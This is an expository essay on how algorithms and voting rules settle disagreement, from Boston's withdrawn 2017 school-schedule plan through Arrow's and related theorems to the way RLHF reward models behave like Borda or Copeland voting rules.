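In 2017, Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of MIT won a contest held by Boston's public schools for an algorithm to plan buses and start times. Their start-time plan was designed to meet goals the district had chosen. Teenagers were to start later because they need more sleep, and young children were to finish earlier so that they could get home before dark. The district also wanted to account for students with medical needs, lower bus costs, and distribute good start times more fairly among racial groups.

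By several of these measures, the plan succeeded. The share of high schools starting after 8 a.m. would have risen from 27 to 94 percent. According to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), about 54 percent of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., the most popular hour. Under the old schedule, white students had the largest share in that hour, at 39 percent.

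But the plan changed the hours of 105 of the city's 125 schools, according to the Boston radio station WBUR (2017). Seventeen schools, mostly for younger children, would have opened at least two hours earlier. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) described some of the families who stood to lose. One elementary school's day would have ended at 1:55 p.m. instead of 4:10, and working parents expected to pay thousands of dollars for extra child care. The Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other students, would have opened at 7:15 instead of 8:30. The family of one Henderson pupil, a three-year-old with a feeding tube, needed almost two hours to get her out of the house.

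More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan. The MIT team noticed that most of the critics at one heated meeting came from wealthier parts of the city. But the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and a civil rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, because poorer families had less flexibility to adjust. The plan had equalized start times among racial groups, but the same start time can be much harder on a nurse with a fixed shift than on a lawyer who can come in late.

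Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the schedule on December 22, 2017, about two weeks after it came out. In his letter, which the Dorchester Reporter printed in *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that the schedule would have met the district's academic goals but had disrupted families more than officials intended. But the teachers' union pointed out that the withdrawal was bad news for families who wanted high schools to start later, and for schools whose day would still end after 4:10 p.m. The district also gave up as much as $15 million in savings.

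Bertsimas said later that parents struggle to see the big picture when a change hurts their own children, according to K-12 Dive. That is surely true of some parents, but others may have seen the big picture and given more weight to stability than the district did. The Regulatory Review notes that the team could have rerun the algorithm with more weight on stability, and that the result would have been less equitable. The algorithm could have produced either schedule, but the city had to decide how much disruption a fairer schedule was worth.

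Some of the same researchers later gave parents, principals and officials in San Francisco interactive tools for exploring the trade-offs. *Later school start times need not blow up transportation budgets* (Delarue et al., November 2026) reports that these tools helped the city's schools adopt later start times and cut bus costs. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) attributes Boston's failure to people feeling excluded, and tests whether a language model could take over some of this consultation. The researchers had AI agents play parents, principals and officials with hidden preferences, and each agent discussed a ten-school version of the San Francisco problem with an AI adviser. The adviser found the best schedule for the agent it was talking to 65 percent of the time after a conversation, compared with 17 percent after a single exchange. Such an adviser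 could help a parent and a bus manager each work out what they want, but they might still disagree, and see more precisely by how much.

*A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (Guan, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes work with a North Carolina district to redraw the areas served by 67 schools. The researchers used more than 8,000 survey responses to set the weights on shorter drives, mixing students from richer and poorer areas, and keeping classmates together. More than half of the respondents were white, compared with about a third of students, so the researchers corrected for race. They also left out the factor that respondents most often ranked first, a school's academic performance grade, because the district's own decisions can change it. Their first classification put about 40 percent of students in poorer areas. District officials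 noticed that it missed some rural areas with many low-income white students, and a broader definition raised the figure to about 50 percent. The researchers explain each of these decisions, and most seem reasonable, but many were choices about whose interests to count and how, which could not be settled by the survey results.

### Goals that everyone shares

Someone might reply that a government should give its optimizer only goals that nearly everyone shares, such as shorter hospital waits, safe roads and honest tenders. On this view, a system that pursued only these goals would not need to take sides.

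A government can sometimes choose between policies without siding with one group against another. If a fourth policy, D, gave each group 4 points, all three would prefer C to D, and the government could reject D without offending anyone. Boston's bus routes may have been close to this. The district kept the algorithm's new routes even after it dropped the start times. It eliminated about 50 unnecessary routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year.

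Most of Boston's goals for school start times were popular. Many of the angry parents told WBUR that they supported the changes for high schools. But the city could not fully achieve later high school starts, earlier elementary school starts, cheaper buses and stable family routines all at once, and people who shared all four goals could still disagree about which to compromise on. An objective has to specify how much of one goal to give up for another, such as how many dollars of savings justify moving a school's opening by an hour.

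People can also come into conflict because they want the same thing. In the district's survey, respondents overwhelmingly preferred a start between 8 and 8:30. To save money, the district staggered start times so that buses could make more than one trip, which meant some schools had to open outside that half hour. Even if everyone agreed on the best start time, someone would still have to decide whose children got it. Hospital patients likewise all want to be treated soon, but only one can have the next free operating theater.

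A cautious designer might let the system act only when nobody would lose. In the three-policy example, the system could then replace D with C, but it could never move between A, B and C, because group 3 does best under C and worst under A, while groups 1 and 2 have the opposite ranking. Whichever of those three policies was already in force would stay. If that was A, group 3 would remain at 1 point as long as either other group objected to a change.

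## What voting theory says about neutral collective choice

A system that acts only when nobody would lose will mostly leave things as they are. A bolder proposal is to give the system no values of its own and have it follow the public's. The hospital system would ask citizens how to weigh a village clinic against another surgeon in the capital, and act on their answers. Since citizens disagree, it would need a *social choice rule*, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective choice or ranking. Mathematicians and economists have studied such rules since the 1780s and have proved fairly precise limits on how neutral a rule can be.

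### Majority rule between two options

Voting theorists usually start with two conditions. *Neutrality between options* means that renaming the options renames the result and changes nothing else. For example, if every voter switched sides on whether to keep or close a maternity ward, the result would switch too. *Anonymity* means that it does not matter which voter cast which ballot, so a minister's vote counts no more than a nurse's.

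In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that these conditions, together with two others, leave only one rule for choosing between two options. Let vᵢ be 1 if voter i votes for the first option and −1 if voter i votes for the second. The rule f turns the votes into 1, −1 or, for a tie, 0. May's conditions, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives them, are:

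- **Universal domain:** f gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- **Anonymity:** f gives the same result if voters trade ballots.
- **Neutrality:** f(−v₁, …, −vₙ) = −f(v₁, …, vₙ).
- **Positive responsiveness:** if some voters switch to an option and nobody switches away from it, the result never moves against that option, and a tie becomes a win for it.

A rule meets all four conditions if and only if it is majority rule. The reasoning is short when the number of voters is even. Because of anonymity, only the number of votes on each side can matter. If the sides are equal, reversing every vote leaves those numbers unchanged, so by neutrality the result must be a tie. By positive responsiveness, one voter who changes sides then settles the matter, and further votes for the winner can't undo it. (An odd number of voters takes one more step.)

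So the proposal works for a yes-or-no question. The hospital system could count the votes, and neither side could complain that the rule favored the other. Requiring a two-thirds majority to close the ward would not be neutral in this sense, though people sometimes have good reasons for such a rule, as when a jury presumes that a defendant is innocent.

The drawback of this neutrality is that the rule can't consider anything except votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the example of Peter, who is very rich, and Paul, who is very poor. Paul wants some of Peter's money, and Peter wants to keep it. If Peter were poor and Paul were rich, they would still want the same things. A rule that treats pairs of options alike whenever people's preferences follow the same pattern must therefore give the same answer in both cases, so it can't allow taking from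 the rich without also allowing taking from the poor.

### Nine voters and three winners

With three options, May's conditions no longer determine a single rule. Suppose a committee of nine must choose a site for a new hospital: the capital (A), a town in the foothills (B) or the mountains (C).

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
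| 2 | B | C | A |

Four well-known rules give these results:

| Rule | How it works | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The option with the most first choices wins | A 4, C 3, B 2 | A |
| Instant runoff | The option with the fewest first choices drops out, and its ballots go to their next choice | B drops out, then C beats A by 5 to 4 | C |
| Borda count | A first choice earns 2 points, a second choice 1 and a third choice 0 | B 11, A 8, C 8 | B |
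| Pairwise majority | The winner beats every other option head to head | B beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 6 to 3 | B |

All four rules are anonymous and neutral between options. A chair who knew the ballots could get any of the three sites chosen by proposing the right procedure, and could truthfully say that it treated every member and every site alike.

The foothills seem to fit the members' preferences best, since that site beats both rivals and nobody ranks it last. But only two of the nine members rank it first.

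The Borda count and pairwise majority can disagree as well. If three voters rank A above B above C and two rank B above C above A, a majority puts A first, but B wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces this dispute to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, and finds good arguments on both sides. (A version of Borda's scoring also turns up in the training of AI models.)

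A committee can stop its chair from picking the winner by fixing the voting rule before anyone knows the ballots, but different rules still favor different kinds of option. Plurality helps an option with a large and united group of supporters, while the Borda count helps one that most people can live with. Political parties usually know which kind they are, so they have reason to fight over the rule long before an election.

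### Condorcet's cycle and Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority has its own problem, which Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose three voters rank the sites A B C, B C A and C A B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever site the group picks, a majority prefers another. If the group votes on two sites first and then puts the winner against the third, the third site always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides where the hospital goes.

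The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. He considered rules that turn voters' rankings into a ranking for society, and proposed five conditions. Each is easy to meet if we give up one of the others:

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that fails only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings | Pairwise majority, used only where cycles can't arise |
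| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Pairwise majority |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y | A fixed ranking that ignores the voters |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Society's ranking of x and y depends only on how voters rank x and y | The Borda count |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no voter whose strict preferences society always adopts | Society copies one voter's ranking |

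Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, is that with a finite number of voters and at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions.

Condorcet's three rankings are the core of one proof. Call a group of voters *decisive* if society ranks x above y whenever all its members do, for any x and y and whatever everyone else wants. By weak Pareto, the group of all voters is decisive. Now take any decisive group with at least two members, split it in two, and suppose that people vote like this:

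| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of the group | A B C |
| Second part of the group | B C A |
| Everyone else, if there is anyone else | C A B |

The whole group prefers B to C, so society ranks B above C. If society also ranks A above C, the first part of the group has prevailed against all other voters, because nobody else prefers A to C. If society does not rank A above C, then B, which is above C, must also be above A. In that case the second part has prevailed, because nobody else prefers B to A.

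If part of a decisive group prevails on one pair of options when everyone else disagrees, that part is decisive on every pair. Suppose it prevails on x over y, its members rank x above y above z, and everyone else ranks y above both x and z. Society then ranks x above y, and by weak Pareto it ranks y above z, so it ranks x above z. By independence, this result depends only on how voters rank x and z, and the other voters could rank those two either way, so the part is decisive on x over z. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs. Every decisive group of two or more voters therefore contains a smaller decisive group, and repeating the split eventually leaves a single voter, who is a dictator.

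According to *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025), Massimo D'Antoni showed that when voters have strict rankings, any rule that respects unanimity and independence and has no dictator produces a cycle for some combination of ballots.

Arrow's conditions include neither anonymity nor neutrality. Non-dictatorship is much weaker than anonymity, since it would allow one voter to have a thousand votes as long as the others sometimes prevailed. So the difficulty arises even when little equality is required. Independence contributes more to it, and people have questioned that condition more often. In the 2000 American presidential election, independence would have required that society's ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore not depend on how voters ranked Ralph Nader, another candidate. But rules that violate independence can be erratic.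 If the three committee members who favor the mountains moved that site to the bottom of their ballots, plurality would elect the foothills instead of the capital, even though nobody had changed how they ranked those two sites against each other.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even weak Pareto, which looks like the safest condition, can conflict with personal freedom. He imagined two men, Lewd and Prude, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then to read it himself, then for nobody to read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. If each man decides about his own reading, Lewd reading ranks above nobody reading, and nobody reading ranks above Prude reading. But both men prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading, so weak Pareto ranks it higher, which completes a cycle. A system that followed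 the public's preferences would often face this problem, because many political preferences are about how other people live.

### Misreported preferences

Arrow's theorem takes voters' rankings as given, but a system that follows the public has to ask for them, and people may not answer honestly. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

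- it accepts every possible combination of rankings;
- it always picks a single winner;
- at least three options can win;
- no voter is a dictator, who always gets the best of the options that can win;
- no voter can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with 15 voters and four options, using a Borda count that gives 4 points for a first choice and 1 for a last.

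| Voters | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | y x z w |
| 6 | x z w y |
| 8 | z x y w |

If everyone votes honestly, z beats x 52 points to 51. But the first voter prefers x to z, and can make x win 52 to 51 by reporting the ranking x y w z instead.

Under majority rule with only two options, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. Some theorists also doubt that misreporting is much of a problem in practice, because a voter needs to know a lot about other people's ballots to do it well, and under some rules finding the best false ballot is computationally hard. Some tactical votes also seem harmless, such as those of Nader supporters who voted for Gore because they preferred him to Bush. These points are fair for ordinary elections but less reassuring for a system that constantly consults the public under a published rule, because organized groups could learn which false answers help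 them and gain influence at the expense of people who answer honestly.

### Ties

May's theorem allows ties, but some decisions, such as where to build a hospital, need a single winner. In *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, Xia (2022) gives a short proof that no rule can always pick a single winner and be both neutral and anonymous. Suppose that one voter prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and the rule picks A. Swap the names of the options on both ballots. Neutrality now requires the rule to pick B. But the swap has only changed which voter cast which ballot, so anonymity requires the rule to still pick A. The same argument applies if the rule first picks B.

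The proof resembles the one about completely neutral objectives. Citizens' preferences usually give the system a basis for choosing one option over another, but symmetrical preferences do not.

The economist Hervé Moulin showed that, with *n* voters and *m* options, a neutral and anonymous rule that always picks one winner exists if and only if *m* is not a sum of divisors of *n* greater than 1, where the same divisor may appear more than once. The committee of nine can't have such a rule for three sites, because 3 divides 9. No such rule could pick a winner if three members held each of the rankings A B C, B C A and C A B, which is a larger version of Condorcet's cycle. A tenth member would solve the problem for three sites, since no sum of 2s, 5s and 10s makes 3, but would create one for two sites.

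In practice, people break ties by giving up anonymity, as when the chair has a casting vote, or neutrality, as when the existing policy survives a tie. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves that breaking every tie requires information from outside the contest, such as a coin flip, alphabetical order or a seeding. Xia gives a method of breaking ties that violates anonymity or neutrality only where every rule must.

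Exact ties are rare in large electorates, so tie-breaking is a smaller problem than Arrow's. But a program that picks the first item on its list when two scores are equal has a tie-breaking rule, even if nobody intended one, and the result depends on how someone ordered the list.

### Drawing lots

A coin flip would treat both voters and both options alike in the chances it gives them. The simplest general version is *random dictatorship*, which draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. In the committee, the capital would have a chance of 4/9, the mountains 3/9 and the foothills 2/9. The rule is neutral and anonymous. It also gives voters no reason to misreport, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and its owner would then want it to show their real favorite.

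Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, a voting rule that uses a lottery, respects unanimity and never rewards voters for misreporting their preferences must be a random dictatorship. Such a rule picks one voter at random, not necessarily with equal chances, and adopts that voter's top choice. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) finds the same for rules that can select a set of options, under one standard assumption about how voters compare sets.

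Random dictatorship is fair only before the draw. Afterwards, one person's favorite becomes policy for everyone, and five of the nine members may get the site they like least. If a government makes thousands of small decisions this way, each group will get its way about as often as its numbers warrant. But if it builds only one hospital and the mountain villagers miss their one-in-three chance, no later draw can make up for it. Random dictatorship is also bad at compromise, because an option that everybody ranks second can never win.

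*Maximal lotteries* make more use of majorities. For each pair of options, let M(x, y) be the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A lottery p is maximal if

Σₓ Σᵧ p(x) · M(x, y) · q(y) ≥ 0, for every other lottery q

where p(x) and q(y) are the chances that the two lotteries give to options x and y. In other words, if we draw one option from p and another from q, the one from p has, on average, at least as many supporters. The committee's maximal lottery gives the foothills a probability of 1, because that site beats both others. In Condorcet's cycle, each site gets 1/3.

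Drawing from a plain list of options gave the capital five chances in six when the list named five sites there and one in the mountains. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) shows that adding near-copies of an option can't sway random dictatorship or maximal lotteries in this way. But maximal lotteries sometimes reward misreporting. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) explains that a lottery that never rewards misreporting can't guarantee victory to an option that more than half of voters put first. Under random dictatorship, for example, the favorite of 51 percent of voters still loses 49 percent of the time.

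### Adding up strengths of preference

Rankings leave out how much people care. One villager may desperately need the mountain hospital while two city residents only slightly prefer the capital. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 how a rule could take this into account. He assumed that each person's preferences among risky prospects, and society's too, follow expected utility theory, so that a utility function can represent them. He also assumed that if everybody is indifferent between two prospects, society is as well. It follows that society's utility has the form

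w(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ · uᵢ(x) + b

where uᵢ(x) is person i's utility from option x, aᵢ is the weight on that person, and b is a constant. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, but later writers have supplied sound ones. The result is also fairly robust, since *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that it holds approximately when its assumptions nearly hold.

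The difficulty is in the weights. Multiplying all of somebody's utilities by ten leaves every choice they would make unchanged, even among gambles, but it makes them count ten times as much in the sum. Somebody therefore has to choose a scale for each person. Here are two natural ways of doing it, with invented numbers for a villager and a city resident:

| Scale | Person | Mountain clinic | Night bus | City library |
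|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best option 1, worst 0 | Villager | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| | City resident | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| | **Sum** | 1 | **1.1** | 0.9 |
| Worst option 0, all options add up to 1 | Villager | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0 |
| | City resident | 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| | **Sum** | **0.91** | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The night bus wins on the first scale and the clinic on the second. Both scales apply the same formula to everyone and treat every option alike, and neither changes what the two people want. The second scale happens to reduce the influence of people who like several options.

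Observing people more closely would not settle which scale is right. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) traces the missing weights to the choice of a unit for measuring utility, and finds that several units can be equally valid. If the unit is the value of one more euro to a person, for instance, rich people will tend to count for more, because a euro means less to them and anything they want is therefore worth more euros. Using the value of an hour of free time as the unit would give different weights.

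### People who believe different things

Harsanyi's formula also assumes that people agree about the facts. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, asked what a system should do for people who don't. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green.

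If the robot always splits the cake, each of them expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second plan, even though one of them is going to get nothing. Critch and Russell prove that no robot that maximizes a sum with fixed weights can follow this plan. In general, a plan that nobody could improve for one person without making it worse for another, by their own lights, must use weights that change:

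weight on person i after observations o ∝ wᵢ · Pᵢ(o)

Here wᵢ is the person's starting weight, and Pᵢ(o) is the probability this person's original beliefs gave to the system's later observations, given its actions. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". When everyone has the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

The shift can be large. Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and each year one gives a probability of 0.6 to what then happens while the other gives it 0.4. After ten years, the first party's weight is about 58 times the second's, or 98 percent of the total. The second party has lost nearly all its influence over what the system tries to achieve, even on questions unrelated to the forecasts, such as how much villages matter.

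Critch and Russell see a practical use for this, since countries that each expect to be proved right might prefer a shared AI system to a race to build their own. But their agreement would have the weakness of any bet in which both sides are overconfident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, and suggests that their shared wish is a poor guide to what is best. A government might reasonably refuse to settle policy this way, particularly since children who had no part in the bet would live with the result.

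### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tried to avoid taking sides among people's present opinions. He proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI should act where these hypothetical wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. Yudkowsky did not want programmers to impose their own morality on everyone else, and he hoped to give people less reason to fight over who builds the system.

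Yudkowsky's proposal has advantages over a poll because many disagreements rest on mistakes. People who argue about whether a new clinic would shorten waits might agree once they knew the answer. But the proposal requires choosing one of many possible methods for improving people's wishes, and the choice can affect the result. A devout person might become more devout after reflecting in a religious community and less devout after reading alone. Someone must also decide whose wishes to include. If the improved people still disagree, Arrow's theorem still applies to their rankings. An optimizer that holds back in such cases avoids choosing among those rankings, but it also leaves the existing arrangement in place.

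### Ways around the theorems

The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an illusion. Most social choice theorists now draw the milder conclusion that the theorem rules out a combination of conditions, and that people can often do without one of them.

One solution is to consider only the preferences people are likely to have. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options can be put in a line so that each voter has a favorite and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority cycles can't occur when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. The winner is the median voter's favorite, which is the middle one when all the voters' favorites are put in order along the line. Voters also can't gain by misreporting their preferences when this option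 is chosen, as long as all reports are single-peaked along the same line.

The committee of nine meets this condition. Its sites lie along a road from the capital through the foothills to the mountains, and the fifth of its nine members, counted along that road, favors the foothills. So the three different winners did not depend on strange preferences. The condition makes pairwise majority work well, but it does not guarantee that plurality or instant runoff will pick the same winner.

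The restriction may also fail, because a budget involves health, schools and taxes at once, and voters' views on these need not fall along one line. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when policies differ in more than one dimension, majority rule usually has no stable winner, and a suitable series of votes can lead from any policy to any other. How often cycles occur in practice depends on how voters' preferences are distributed. Cycles would be common in large electorates if every combination of rankings were equally likely, but even small regularities in people's preferences can make them much rarer.

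Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to collect more information than rankings provide. Voters could grade each option from "excellent" to "terrible", and the option with the highest median grade would win. With an odd number of voters, this rule meets versions of all Arrow's conditions. Late in life, Arrow came to accept that grading allows possibilities his framework had left out. But each grade has to mean the same thing on every ballot. If some voters grade much more harshly than others, a similar impossibility result applies. Sen proved that numerical utilities don't help either unless we can compare one person's with another's. Such comparisons make many welfare functions available, and somebody must then choose one.

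Discussion may also help, because people who deliberate together sometimes come to place the options along the same line, even if they still prefer different points on it. In 2013, Christian List and colleagues found evidence of this in deliberative polls, which survey participants before and after organized discussions. But discussion takes time, and whoever prepares it can influence which line people settle on. If the hospital committee's briefing compares the sites by travel time, the foothills site is in the middle. If it compares them by building cost, and the foothills site is the most expensive, the obvious compromise is one of the other two.

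## How training on human feedback settles disagreement

Companies that train chatbots ask many annotators which of two answers is better and train the system on their replies. Because annotators disagree, the training method has to settle whose preferences prevail. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that these methods act as voting rules even when their designers mean to stay agnostic about how to combine people's views.

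### From comparisons to a trained system

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe its usual steps:

1. Developers start with a *base model*, a language model that can already write fluent answers, and have it write several answers to the same question.
2. Annotators compare the answers two at a time and pick the better one.
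3. The developers fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score, so that differences in score predict the annotators' choices.
4. They train the base model to write answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving far from its original behavior.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which Ernst Zermelo had already used in 1929 to rate players in tournaments. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the formula predicts that an annotator will prefer y to y′ with probability

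P(y over y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, a lead of one point means 73 percent, and a lead of two points means 88 percent. To find the scores, a computer minimizes the total of this quantity over all comparisons:

loss = log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the chosen answer trails by two points. Training adjusts the scores to minimize this loss, so that they fit the annotators' choices as well as possible.

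The formula assumes that all annotators judge by the same standard and sometimes make mistakes. If 60 percent of them prefer one answer because of their politics, the reward model treats them like a single person who would pick that answer six times in ten. This is sensible when people are judging whether a recipe is clear, but on a political question it treats real disagreement as random error.

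### The Borda count in the reward model

Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that identifies the voting rule. Suppose that the developers have unlimited comparisons and that the reward model is flexible enough to give each answer any score. Define the Borda score of an answer as its average chance of beating an answer drawn at random from those up for comparison:

Borda(y) = E[P(y over z)]

Here z is the randomly drawn answer and P(y over z) is the share of annotators who prefer y to it. The theorem is that the reward model ranks the answers in the order of their Borda scores. When annotators have complete rankings and every answer is equally likely to be drawn, this order is the same as the Borda count's, which awards points for first, second and third place.

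The proof takes only a few steps. At the scores that minimize the loss, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference. Working out this condition for the score of y gives

Borda(y) = E[σ(r(y) − r(z))]

so the scores make each answer's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one. Now let f(t) be the predicted average win rate of an answer with score t. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so f is an increasing function. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)) for every answer, one answer has a higher Borda score than another if and only if it has a higher reward.

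The Borda count tends to favor widely acceptable options. That may suit a chatbot with millions of users, but critics have long complained that the rule rewards blandness. Using it is a substantive choice about how to treat minorities and majorities, and developers can follow the four steps without realizing that they are making that choice.

### A badly written answer that changes the winner

Suppose a health ministry trains a chatbot, and someone asks it whether a village clinic should stay open. It generates two answers, X in favor of closing the clinic and Y in favor of keeping it open. Three of five annotators prefer X, so X gets the higher reward.

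A third answer, Z, makes the same case as Y, but badly. Three annotators rank the answers X, Y, Z, and the other two rank them Y, Z, X.

| Comparison | Prefer the first answer | Prefer the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 3 | 2 |
| X and Z | 3 | 2 |
| Y and Z | 5 | 0 |

Y wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, X wins 6 and Z wins 2, so Y now has the highest Borda score, although no annotator has changed their mind about the clinic. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these numbers gives Y a reward of 0.31, X 0 and Z −1.24 (only the differences matter). The reward model therefore predicts that people will prefer Y to X 58 percent of the time, but only 40 percent of the annotators did. This error arises because the model scores all three options on a single scale. Everybody prefers Y to Z, while X beats Z only narrowly, so the best fit puts Y above X.

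Many developers clean their data before fitting the reward model by replacing the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the voting rule from Borda to the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. X beats both of its rivals, Y beats one and Z beats none, so the chatbot would learn to argue for closing the clinic. Here the cleaning reverses the chatbot's position on a public question, though an engineer might regard it as a way to remove errors. Cleaning can also hide minorities. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority labels under-represented some social groups.

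Z is nearly a copy of Y, and voting theorists have known for decades that near-copies can change the result of a Borda count. Near-copies matter more in AI training because a language model easily produces the same answer in many wordings. More copies of an answer do not always help it. If the list also included three rewordings of Y that annotators could not tell from the original, X would win again, by 15 points to 14.5 (counting a tie as half a win for each side), because X would also beat each rewording 3–2.

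Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward learning has this weakness and propose a remedy. They weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer on the list, so many rewordings of an answer together count for about as much as one answer. In a test where language models wrote and annotated the answers, near-duplicates changed the standard rewards significantly more than the weighted ones. But the remedy requires a measure of how similar two answers are, and one based on wording might treat "the clinic should close" and "the clinic should not close" as near-duplicates.

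### The influence of the base model

The base model affects the result because it usually writes the answers that annotators compare, and the Borda scores depend on how often it writes each one. In the clinic example, Y gets a higher reward than X if Z makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn for comparison, and a lower one if Z makes up less than that. The chatbot's position would therefore depend on how often the base model writes a bad defense of the clinic.

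The base model also matters in the fourth step. If training works perfectly, the finished model gives answer y with a probability proportional to

π_base(y) · e^(β · r(y))

where π_base(y) is the probability that the base model would have given that answer and β sets how strongly training pushes toward high rewards. If the base model was equally likely to give each of the three answers, β = 1 makes the chatbot give Y 51 percent of the time, X 38 percent and Z 11 percent. With β = 10, it gives Y 95 percent of the time, so a view that two annotators in five preferred takes up nearly all of the chatbot's answers. But at β = 1, X would remain the more common answer if the base model had written it at least 1.4 times as often as Y.

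*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) describes training as a voting rule with two inputs, the annotators' ballots and the base model's probabilities. It applies this description to *direct preference optimization*, a popular method that doesn't use a separate reward model. The method's output is guaranteed to follow the Borda order when every annotator ranks all the answers and the base model gives each answer the same probability. Real base models give some answers higher probability than others because of their training text, which wasn't written to vote on those answers.

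### How much welfare comparisons can lose

A comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not how much it matters to them. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the resulting loss with a quantity called *distortion*. They assume that each answer gives each user a utility between 0 and 1. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility a system could have achieved to the average utility it does achieve. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility that was possible.

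The size of the loss depends on η (eta), which measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. Each annotator prefers answer y to y′ with probability σ(η · (u(y) − u(y′))), where u is that annotator's own utility.

With η = 5, someone who gets a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one 99 percent of the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

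(η / 2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are many possible answers. For η = 5, this is about 2.5. The proof relies on a minority with a strong preference. Suppose that 5 percent of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others, while the remaining 95 percent get 0.02 from every answer except the special one. With these numbers, every comparison comes out at about 50–50, so the data give no hint that one answer is special. Yet its average utility is 0.05, against 0.019 for each of the others. A method that sees only the comparisons can do no better than guess, and the minority will usually lose the one answer it cares about.

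The Borda count does worse than this limit. Its distortion for η = 5 is above 2.5 and could be as high as 6.4. With the penalty for moving away from the base model, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η. This happens when annotators mostly compare the base model's usual answers with an answer it almost never gives, so the rewards carry little information about which of the usual answers is better.

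*Nash learning from human feedback* reaches the limit exactly. It trains a model so that, on average, people like its answers at least as much as those of any other model that stays equally close to the base model. Without that restriction, it amounts to the maximal lotteries of voting theory. But Holliday and colleagues show that if the penalty for moving away from the base model is too weak, the model can become less likely to give an answer after an annotator ranks it higher. The result can also depend on the order in which developers train on two batches of feedback.

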